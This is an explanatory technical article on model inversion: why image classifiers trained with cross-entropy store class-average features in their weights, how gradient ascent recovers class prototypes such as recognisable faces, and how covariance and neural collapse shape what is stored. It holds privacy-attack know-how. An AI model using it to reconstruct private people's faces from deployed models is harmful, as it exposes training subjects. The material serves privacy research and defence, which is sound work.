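# Why Neural Classifiers Leak Class Prototypes

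## The explanation and the terms it uses

Model inversion is the practice of searching for an input that a trained classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class, to learn about the data used to train it. In the usual example, an organisation trains a face recognition program on photographs of a few dozen people until it can name them in new pictures, and keeps the photographs private. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) showed that someone with only a person's name and access to the program can still produce a recognisable picture of that person's face. The picture is a class prototype, an input that shows what the model has learned a class typically looks like, and it need not match any of the photographs. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) gives a more benign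 example, the "typical" 5 produced from a network trained to read handwritten digits.

The program turns a face into a name. It contains no image files, and nobody designed it to turn a name back into a face. The standard explanation of why it can do so has three parts. Training stores average class features in the model's weights, the model's confidence rises smoothly towards those features, and anyone who can differentiate the model with respect to its input can follow that rise. Weights, confidence, features and differentiation have exact meanings here, so this section defines them first.

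### How a classifier turns an image into a name

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes $x$ and picks one of $C$ classes, in this case names. The weights, written together as $\theta$, are the function's adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them.

The simplest classifier is linear. It has a separate list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$, as long as the image itself, and it computes

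$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c .$$

The formula multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b_c$. The raw score $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. A deep network repeats this kind of step in layers. In the notation of *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024), layer $i$ computes $l_i = \phi_i(l_{i-1}w_i + b_i)$ from the previous layer's output $l_{i-1}$, where $\phi_i$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of the middle layers are the network's internal features. The last layer usually computes logits by the same linear formula, with features in place of pixels.

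The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k(x)}} .$$

The probability $p_c$ is the model's confidence in class $c$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest confidence. With three people and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidences are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding ten to all three leaves the confidences unchanged. Confidence in a class can therefore rise while its own logit stays the same, which is awkward for anyone who wants to see what the class looks like. If the first logit stays at 2 while the others drop to −1 and −2, confidence in the first person rises from 0.67 to 0.94.

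Training needs a measure of error, and for classifiers the common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_y(x).$$

The loss is 0.41 when the confidence in the right name is 0.67 and 0.07 when it is 0.94, and it grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero.

### Training moves the weights, inversion moves the image

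Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each adjustable number, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes when that number goes up a little. The method takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a step size $\eta$, training is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

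In practice each step uses a small random batch of the images. The images stay fixed throughout and the weights move.

Inversion keeps the loss and swaps the roles. The attacker picks a target class $c$, starts from some neutral image, and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x, c; \theta).$$

Now the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, which gives the effect on the loss of brightening that pixel slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described their method as the training procedure with the image in place of the weights. Finding the input gradient takes little extra computation. As the equations in Mazzone and colleagues' paper show, a training step already passes an error signal backwards from the last layer to the first to find the weight gradients. Carrying the signal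 one step further, past the first layer's weights, gives the derivative with respect to the input.

The two updates also differ in their use of the training images, which appear only in the first formula. Anything the final picture shows about a particular person must therefore have come through $\theta$ or from the attacker's outside knowledge.

Most current attacks do bring some along, in the form of an image prior. This is outside knowledge of what natural images look like, usually an image generator $G$ trained on public pictures. The generator turns a short list of numbers $v$, the latent code, into a realistic image, and the attacker searches over codes and leaves the pixels to $G$. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, write the general form as

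$$v^* \in \arg\min_v \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{id}}(G(v)) + \lambda R(v),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{id}}$ is a loss such as cross-entropy for the target identity and $R$ is an optional penalty on unlikely codes, with strength $\lambda$. The input gradient still does the steering. The chain rule carries it back through the generator to the code.

### Three claims

With the terms in place, the standard explanation comes apart into three statements:

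1. The weights store averages of the features that each class's training examples share.
2. The model's confidence in a class rises smoothly as an input moves towards those averages.
3. The attacker can differentiate the model's output with respect to its input.

We can call the three claims the storage claim, the slope claim and the gradient claim. Any of them can hold without the others, though people tend to state them together as if each led to the next. The gradient claim requires no stored data, because anyone who holds a network's weights can differentiate it, even if the weights are random and the network has never processed a face. The storage claim can hold without the slope claim if a network stores class averages faithfully but its confidence stays at zero until the input is almost right and then jumps to one. If the owner takes a model whose confidence rises gradually and puts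 it behind a web service that returns only names, the slope exists but the attacker has no derivative to follow.

The storage claim is also more specific than it sounds. Gradient descent keeps features that lower the loss, which are the ones that help tell the classes apart. In a face dataset, every person's average face has two eyes, so that feature doesn't help the model choose between names. A model might also rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class on new data but that people cannot see and that tiny changes to the input can flip. Weights full of such patterns would hold plenty of information about a class without containing an image of its average member.

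### Where the explanation comes from

Two groups of researchers built the explanation, and they wanted different things from it. The gradient claim came first, from people trying to understand their own networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked what a single unit deep inside a network responds to, and proposed to search for the input that excites it most:

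$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(\theta, x).$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activation and $\theta$ is fixed. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ fixes the size of the input, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making the image more intense. They named the method activation maximisation and noted that it applies to any network whose gradients one can compute. They also pointed out that the best input for a first-layer unit is already known to be proportional to the unit's weights.

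Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to whole classes. They looked for the image that maximises $z_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$. They used the logit rather than the confidence, since confidence can rise just because other classes' scores fall. For a linear classifier this problem has an exact solution, $x = w_c / 2\lambda$, which is a picture of the class's weights. For a deep network it has none, and the search finds only a local optimum. The paper describes the images as depicting "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet" (a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time). That phrase already contains a version of the storage claim. The teaching notes *Cs231n Linear Classification* make a more careful claim, for linear models only, that each row of weights is a template for one class and the score comes from comparing the template with the image. *Methods for Interpreting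 and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the word prototype for the input that maximises $\log p_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, and justifies gradient ascent by noting that class probabilities have a gradient.

Research on privacy attacks led to the same search. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu et al., 2024) dates model inversion to 2014, when an attack on a linear model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin inferred a patient's genetic marker. The attack tried every possible value of the marker and kept the most probable one. That is feasible for a single marker but not for an image with thousands of pixels, so the 2015 face attack used gradient descent instead, which made it a form of activation maximisation.

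Since then privacy papers have stated all three claims, though seldom together. *The Secret Revealer* (2019) argues that a highly predictive model must tie features strongly to labels, and that attackers exploit this tie. A strong correlation is weaker than a stored average, so this supports only part of the storage claim. *Robust Privacy* (2026) is similarly modest about the slope claim. It says that outputs react to small changes in the input, which gives the attacker a signal for step-by-step improvement. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats the gradient claim as part of what full access to a model means. The popular version is simpler than any of these. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, the documentation of a commercial security-testing tool, describes an optimiser that climbs the "confidence surface" to its peak, which it identifies with the input that the model most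 strongly associates with the class.

### Prototype, class mean and training example

Later writers take the word "average" from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), in which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues explain how inversion differs from membership inference, an attack that decides whether a given record was in the training set. They describe the input that inversion constructs as "simply an average of the features that 'characterize' the class", and not a member of the training set. In face recognition each class is one person, so the result is an average of photographs of that person and people can recognise it. Where a class holds many different people or objects, Shokri and colleagues expect the result to be meaningless, a condition that retellings tend to drop. They illustrate their description but do not derive it from how the model learned.

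The wording also conflates two averages that need separate names. A class mean over raw inputs averages the photographs pixel by pixel, while a class mean over internal features averages the numbers they produce in some layer of the network. For one portrait facing left and one facing right, the pixel mean is a double exposure. The feature mean is a list of numbers that many images, or none, may produce.

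Neither mean has to coincide with the prototype, as a one-pixel example shows. Suppose the pixel's brightness $x$ follows a bell curve centered at −1 for class A and +1 for class B, both with variance 1, and the classes are equally common. The correct confidence in B is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. It is 0.88 at B's class mean and above 0.99 at $x = 3$, where examples of B are rare, and it keeps rising as $x$ increases. An attacker who changes $x$ to raise this confidence will therefore move past the class mean, and only a size limit, a penalty or an image prior will stop the search.

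A training example, by contrast, is one particular record from the dataset. Writers disagree on whether inversion can return one. Fang and colleagues describe inversion as allowing an adversary to "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, says in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that inversion recovers class representatives and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. The search procedure supports NIST's reading. Its objective specifies a class, not an individual record, so even if the search produced a training photograph, the procedure would not identify it as one. Liu and Zhu use "recovery" for obtaining class representatives and "reconstruction" for obtaining training data. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, calls any image that an attack produces a reconstruction.

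Two related attacks are easy to confuse with model inversion. The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) targets actual training examples by a different method, which the paper compares with model inversion. Gradient inversion uses the weight gradients that participants share while they train a model together. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, it often targets the particular images in a batch, whereas model inversion queries a finished network for a class representative.

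### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

How much of the explanation an attacker can use depends on access. The literature distinguishes three levels, which Liu and Zhu set out formally:

| Access | What the attacker obtains for an input $x$ |
|---|---|
| White-box | The weights $\theta$ and every intermediate result, hence $\nabla_x L$ wherever the model is differentiable |
| Black-box | The confidences $p_1(x), \dots, p_C(x)$ |
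| Label-only | The name of the class with the highest confidence |

In the earlier example of three people with confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, if a small change to the image raises the first figure to 0.68, a black-box attacker learns that the change helped. A label-only attacker receives the same name as before and learns almost nothing. Papers use these terms differently. Fang and colleagues count label-only access as a kind of black-box access, while Fredrikson and colleagues assume that a black-box service returns confidences unless they say otherwise. Taken literally, the gradient claim covers only white-box access.

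The common measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the targeted class. If an attack produces images $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$ for target classes $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and $E$ is the evaluation classifier, then

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : E(\hat{x}_i) = c_i\,\}.$$

The evaluator has to be separate because the search has already optimised the image against the model under attack, so a high score on that model is weak evidence that the image resembles the intended person. Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) warn of the "adversarial face", an image that scores as a near-perfect match on the attacked network but looks nothing like the person, or like a face at all. They therefore use an "independent critic", a second network with a different architecture. Liu and Zhu also report a stricter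 count, which includes an image only if both the attacked model and the independent evaluator classify it as the intended person. The choice of evaluator is also in dispute, since Smith, Torp and Breuer (*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, 2026) found that two evaluators can score the same images differently.

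## How cross-entropy training puts class averages into a linear classifier

The claim that a classifier's weights store class averages is easiest to check in a linear classifier, because each class's weights can be displayed as a picture. The attacker's search depends on the same weights. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2026) shows that the input gradient of such a model consists of differences between the classes' weight vectors, weighted by the model's confidences. After a single training step, the weights hold class averages, so an attacker has something to recover. Further training changes the picture, sometimes beyond recognition.

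### What one image adds to the weights

For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}.$$

If the logit $z_c$ goes up slightly, the second term rises at the rate $p_c$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if $c$ is the correct class and otherwise stays the same. Let the target $t_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Then

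$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c .$$

Since $z_c = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the derivative of the logit with respect to $w_c$ is the image $x$ itself, and the chain rule gives $\nabla_{w_c} L = (p_c - t_c)\,x$. The training update is therefore

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (t_{ic} - p_{ic})\,x_i .$$

The factor $t_{ic} - p_{ic}$ is the model's error on image $i$ for class $c$. It is a single number, so the step multiplies every pixel of the image by the same amount before adding the image to the weights. In the earlier example, the model's confidences for three people were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first name is correct, the step adds 0.33 times the photograph to the first person's weights and subtracts 0.24 and 0.09 times the photograph from the other two people's weights, with all three changes scaled by $\eta/N$.

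It helps to split the sum in two:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (t_{ic} - p_{ic})\,x_i \;=\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } c} x_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ic}\,x_i .$$

The first term is the sum of the class's own images, and it is the same at every step. The second is the sum of all images, each weighted by the model's current confidence in the class, and it changes as the model learns. The labels appear only in the first term, so they affect training only through each class's size and the mean of its raw images. If the images were relabelled without changing any class's size or mean, gradient descent on the full dataset would produce exactly the same classifier. The storage claim is true of every linear model in this narrow sense, but the finished weights need not look like class means, because the second term can reshape them a great deal.

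### The first step

Start with all weights at zero. Every logit is then zero, and the model gives each of the $C$ classes a confidence of $1/C$. If the classes are balanced, with $N/C$ images each, the update becomes

$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{C}\,(\mu_c - \mu),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class mean over raw inputs and $\mu$ is the mean of all the images. The constants $b_c$ do not move, because the errors for each class add up to zero.

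In a two-pixel example, suppose the images of class 1 average (0.8, 0.2), bright on the left and dark on the right, and those of class 2 average (0.2, 0.8). The overall mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the class 1 average differs from it by (0.3, −0.3). With a step size of 1, the first update for class 1 is half that difference, (0.15, −0.15), and the update for class 2 is (−0.15, 0.15). Drawn as an image with grey for zero, the class 1 weights have a light left pixel and a dark right one, like the class's average image but with less contrast.

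The second step is smaller. Suppose for simplicity that every image equals its class mean. After the first step, the model's confidence in the correct class is 0.545, so the error has dropped from 0.5 to 0.455. The next update for class 1 is (0.137, −0.137), in the same direction as the first.

Subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all classes share, such as the two eyes in every face. The weights hold the difference between a person's average photograph and the average across all people, so an attacker would need to get the common part from somewhere else to reconstruct a full face.

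The first update also depends on class balance. If class 1 supplies only a tenth of the images in a two-class problem, its first update is $\eta(0.05\,\mu_1 - 0.45\,\mu_2)$. In the two-pixel case that is (−0.05, −0.35), which is mostly the other class's average with its sign flipped. Real training starts from small random weights rather than zero, but the confidences still begin close to $1/C$, so the formula approximately describes the first change to those weights.

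### Later steps and the effect of a penalty

Every later step adds the same images again with different multipliers. Starting from zero, the weights after $T$ steps are therefore

$$w_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ic}\,x_i, \qquad a_{ic} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\big(t_{ic} - p_{ic}^{(s)}\big),$$

where $p_{ic}^{(s)}$ is the confidence at step $s$. The coefficients are positive for the class's own images and negative for all others. A linear classifier's weights are thus always a weighted sum of the class's images minus a weighted sum of everyone else's. How much they resemble the class mean depends on how equal the coefficients are.

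Model owners often add an L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_c \|w_c\|^2$, to the average loss in order to keep the weights small. This gives the final coefficients a simple form. At the optimum the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel, so

$$w_c = \frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (t_{ic} - p_{ic})\,x_i .$$

The formula no longer depends on the history of training, and it weights each image in proportion to the error that remains on it. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proved the formula for the last layer of any network, with internal features in place of $x$. The linear classifier is the special case in which the features are the pixels.

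A strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the confidences stay close to $1/C$ and all the images of a class have nearly the same error. With balanced classes, the formula then gives roughly $(\mu_c - \mu)/(2\lambda C)$, the same result as a single gradient step of size $1/(2\lambda)$. With a weak penalty, the model can fit most images almost perfectly, so their errors nearly vanish and the hard images contribute most of the sum.

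Four images show the change in numbers. Measure brightness from mid-grey, so that the class means become (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). Class 1 has one clear image, (0.5, −0.2), and one borderline image, (0.1, −0.4), which lies closer to the other class. The two images of class 2 are the negatives of these. Solving the equation for several penalties gives the following:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Error left on the clear image | Error left on the borderline image | Borderline image's share of the class's coefficients | Weights of class 1 |
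|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.482 | 50% | (0.07, −0.07) |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 65% | (2.7, −3.7) |
| 0.000001 | 0.000033 | 0.000085 | 72% | (6.3, −10.1) |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0 | 80% | ever larger, in direction (1, −2) |

At $\lambda = 1$ the weights point along the class mean. As the penalty weakens, they turn slowly towards a limiting direction that depends mostly on the borderline image, and they still haven't reached it when the penalty is a million times smaller.

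On real photographs, the images with the largest remaining errors may not be typical of their class. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a set of car and horse images, trained a penalised linear model to separate the two classes, and ranked the training images by the size of their coefficients. Checking images in that order uncovered mislabelled ones about as fast as using influence functions, a standard tool that estimates how much each example changes the loss. The images that contributed most to the "car" weights therefore included many pictures of horses.

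Because the formula is an exact sum, the weights can reveal a single training example as well as class averages. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who has the weights of a model such as logistic regression (the two-class form of softmax regression) and knows every training example except one. The attacker subtracts the known examples' contributions from the optimality equation, which leaves the missing image multiplied by its error. The matching equation for the constant $b_c$ gives the error by itself, and dividing the first result by this error recovers the image. In the four-image example with $\lambda = 1$, the leftover for the clear image is about (0.24, −0.095) and its error is 0.475, so the division gives (0.5, −0.2).

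This argument holds even if the model has not overfitted, but only if the owner trained it all the way to the optimum. Balle and colleagues call their own attacker unrealistic. An ordinary attacker knows none of the other images and has far fewer equations than unknowns, so they can recover only the mixture from the weights alone. For deep networks, where no such equation is available, Balle and colleagues use a different method.

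### When the weights equal the class-mean difference exactly

With cross-entropy, the match to the class means is only approximate, because the errors differ slightly between images at any finite penalty. The match can be exact for a support vector machine, which is a closely related linear classifier with a different loss. That loss is zero once an image's score clears a fixed margin, and it grows linearly as the score falls below the margin. Every image below the margin therefore has the same strength of influence on the weights, however far below it is.

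Carmichael and Marron (2017) proved in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that a two-class support vector machine has two thresholds for the penalty on errors relative to the penalty on the weights. Below the first, if the classes are balanced, the weights point exactly along the difference of the class means. Above the second, if a linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights equal the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. Both thresholds depend only on class sizes and distances between images. For the four images above, they are 0.86 and 3.09, so the support vector machine makes the whole transition within a factor of four, while the cross-entropy model's weights are still changing direction after a factor of a million.

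In one illustration, Carmichael and Marron drew 20 points for each of two classes and then added one extra point to one class. With a small penalty for errors, the weights then pointed from the mean of the smaller class to a "cropped" mean of the larger one, which ignores some of the points far from the boundary. This direction no longer matched the true mean difference exactly, but the angle between the two stayed small.

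A model that stores little besides class means can still classify well. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an earlier finding about two balanced classes that form Gaussian clouds with the same spread in every direction. However many examples there were, the classifier did best on new data with an infinitely strong penalty. The result holds for squared error and the support vector machine's loss. This makes sense because the direction between the means is the best one for separating round clouds, and weighting some examples more than others only adds noise. When the classes were unbalanced, the best penalty was finite.

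### Training without a penalty

Many training sets contain fewer images than each image has pixels. A few hundred photographs of ten thousand pixels each are almost always linearly separable, meaning some set of weights classifies them all correctly. Without a penalty on the weights, the loss then has no minimum. Once every image is classified correctly, doubling the weights doubles the margin by which each correct class outscores the others, which lowers the loss further, so the weights grow as long as training continues.

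Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent ends up pointing along the maximum-margin solution, although nobody has asked for a margin. For softmax cross-entropy with $C$ classes this is, for almost every separable dataset, the solution of

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_C}\; \sum_{k=1}^{C}\|w_k\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad w_{y_i}^\top x_i \ge w_k^\top x_i + 1 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every } k \ne y_i .$$

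This happens because each image counts in proportion to its error, which is about $e^{-m}$ when the correct logit leads by $m$. An image with a lead of 5 has an error of 0.0067 and one with a lead of 10 has an error of 0.000045, so the first counts about 150 times as much in the next update. Once the weights have doubled, the leads are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the images with the smallest leads, the support vectors, still contribute to the updates, so the limiting weights are a weighted sum of those images alone.

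In the four-image example, the limit is the direction (1, −2). Both images of each class are support vectors, weighted one to four. The nearest image is 0.40 from this boundary, compared with 0.35 for a boundary based on the class means. In a face recogniser, a person's support vectors would be the photographs most easily confused with somebody else's, perhaps because of a turned head or bad light. A sum of these photographs still consists of that person's images, but it may leave out the typical ones.

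Real training usually doesn't get very far towards this limit. The loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps, but for almost all datasets the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as one over the logarithm of that number. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the size of the weights with a slow rotation of their direction. Soudry and colleagues also tracked an image network over 4,000 passes through its training data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of its last layer only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

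Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a penalty. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, for separable data, the weights found by gradient descent converge in direction as training continues if and only if the lowest-loss weights within a size limit converge in direction as the limit is loosened. The two directions are then the same. A briefly trained model is thus like a strongly penalised one, with weights near the class means, and a model trained for a very long time is like one with almost no penalty.

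The theorem holds for plain gradient descent. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, training with momentum or random batches led to the same direction, but training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one. The result also changes if the model learns the constant $b_c$ along with the weights. The minimisation then includes the constant's square, and *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that the limit also depends on how fast the constant learns relative to the weights. None of these changes makes the weights return to the class means.

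### Correlated pixels

The weights differ from the class means partly because some images count more than others. Pixels that vary together cause a larger difference, which more data does not remove.

Suppose each class forms a Gaussian cloud, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each pixel varies and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The logarithm of the odds between the classes is the difference between two Gaussian log-densities. The quadratic terms are identical and cancel, which leaves

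$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(2 \mid x)} = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}.$$

This is a linear function of the image, so a softmax classifier can match it exactly. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's confidences equal the true probabilities, and with enough data training therefore leads to

$$w_1 - w_2 = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

If the pixels all vary equally and independently, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the mean difference, and the standard explanation is right. Now take two pixels with a mean difference of (1, 0). The first pixel is brighter in class 1, and the second is equally bright in both classes. Give both pixels a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then

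$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second pixel has no class difference, yet its weight is four fifths the size of the first pixel's. A person who viewed these weights as a picture would wrongly conclude that class 1 is dark on the right.

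Training gives the second pixel a weight because this makes the classifier more accurate. If most of the variation comes from room lighting, which brightens both pixels together, then the second pixel measures the lighting, and subtracting its value from the first pixel's removes much of the noise. The best possible accuracy is 69 per cent with the first pixel alone and 80 per cent with both.

Gradient descent arrives at this weight through the errors. The first step from zero points along (1, 0), the mean difference. After that, the class 1 images with the largest errors are those whose first pixel is dark. Because the pixels are correlated, the second pixel in these images tends to be dark too, so the error-weighted sum for class 1 gets a negative second entry.

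This effect is probably severe for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar. In the two-pixel case, the shared brightness has a variance of 1.8 and the contrast 0.2. The inverse covariance divides each part of the mean difference by its variance, so it weights the contrast nine times as heavily as the shared brightness. Across a whole image, this favours fine, grainy differences between neighbouring pixels over the broad areas of light and shade that people recognise.

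Neuroscientists met this problem before privacy researchers did, because they often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this fails. It distinguishes a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, the strength of the signal in each measurement. The two generally differ because the filter has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal. In one constructed example, a measurement that doesn't differ between the classes gets twice the weight of the one that does.

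Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated data laid out as an 8 × 8 image. The signal was one blob in the upper left corner and another of opposite sign in the lower left. A stronger distractor, unrelated to the classes, occupied both upper corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples and fitted logistic regression to each dataset. The weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Without a regularization penalty, the weights' correlation with the true pattern was only 0.44.

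An L2 penalty tuned for accuracy on held-out data raised that correlation to 0.76. This fits the earlier result that a penalty moves the weights towards the class means, but a penalty tuned for accuracy leaves them well short of the means. In the regularised version of the inverse-covariance formula, the penalty adds a constant to each pixel's variance. In the two-pixel example, adding 1 changes the weights to (0.60, −0.24), and adding 10 changes them to (0.091, −0.007), which is almost the direction of the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues are right to warn that regularisation does not by itself make weights readable, though a very strong L2 penalty would come close.

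Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, which undoes the inverse. In the two-pixel example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the false dark pixel is gone. In the simulation the patterns obtained this way had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth, whichever penalty had produced the weights. On real recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, the filters had a grainy structure that matched no plausible source in the brain, while the patterns were smooth and a single source explained each of them almost perfectly. Brain researchers still use the conversion, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

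So a linear classifier's weights can fully encode the difference between its class means without looking like that difference when viewed as an image. Recovering the difference requires the covariance of the training images, which the weights do not contain. An attacker who has only the model would have to estimate the covariance from other pictures of the same kind, such as public photographs of faces.

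## What a deep network stores about a class

A linear classifier has one set of weights per class, and each set has the same shape as an input image. In a deep network, these two properties belong to different layers. The last layer has one weight vector per class, but those vectors multiply internal features, while the first layer multiplies pixels but has no units assigned to particular classes. Class averages appear in both layers, but neither layer stores an image of the class's average member.

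### Neural collapse in the last layer

Let $h(x)$ be the features that the last layer receives, so that the logit is $z_c = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$. From here on, $\mu_c$ is the class mean over these features and $\mu_G$ is their mean over all training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and measured how the features change. Late in training, features and weights settled into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties, each of them a limit that training approaches:

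1. Variability collapse: all training images of a class get the same features, namely $\mu_c$.
2. Simplex arrangement: the centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, with cosine $-1/(C-1)$. No wider common angle is possible.
3. Self-duality: the weight vector $w_c$ becomes proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$, with the same factor for every class.
4. Nearest-centre decisions: the network picks the class whose mean is closest to $h(x)$.

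Self-duality is the storage claim, moved from pixels to features. It follows from variability collapse and the simplex arrangement. In a linear classifier, the weights drift away from the class means because hard images count for more than easy ones and because pixels vary together within a class. Once all images of a class have identical features, neither can happen. Take the formula for a model with an L2 penalty, with features in place of pixels, and let $e$ be the error that remains on every image. By symmetry, the model spreads $e$ evenly over the $C-1$ wrong classes, so

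$$w_c = \frac{1}{2\lambda C}\Big(e\,\mu_c - \frac{e}{C-1}\sum_{k \ne c}\mu_k\Big) = \frac{e}{2\lambda (C-1)}\,(\mu_c - \mu_G).$$

Papyan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a model without a penalty, starting from the maximum-margin limit.

Their experiments used conditions that favour collapse. Every class had the same number of images, there was no data augmentation, and training ran for 300 to 350 passes, long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training set. But collapse is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that its signs appear before training error reaches zero. A model whose training stopped early will therefore still show some collapse.

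The pattern also may not hold for images outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of ResNet18, a standard network, collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images (small photographs in ten classes) but not on the test images. An attacker's synthetic image is also new to the network, so high confidence does not mean that its features sit at the class mean.

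A collapsed last layer also holds less information about a class than the word "average" suggests. With ten classes, every pair of centred class means forms an angle of 96.4 degrees, whether the pair is cat and dog or cat and lorry. Apart from rotation and scale, the arrangement is the same for every balanced ten-class dataset. The earlier layers, which map cat pictures to the cat vector, hold the information about what a cat looks like.

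### Which networks collapse

Most proofs of neural collapse treat the features as free variables that the optimiser can place anywhere. *CÆNL* (2026) notes that this leaves out how a real network learns its features. Two papers from 2025 go beyond this simplification.

In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the lowest-loss solutions of regularized ResNets and transformers come closer to full collapse as depth grows. Each block in these networks adds a change to its input. Suppose $L$ blocks together have to multiply a number by $e^a$. If each block multiplies it by $1 + a/L$, the penalty on the weights is about $L\,(a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. A deep enough network can therefore move each training image's features to the ideal position with almost no weight penalty. The proof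 moves the features of one image at a time, using a separate group of blocks for each.

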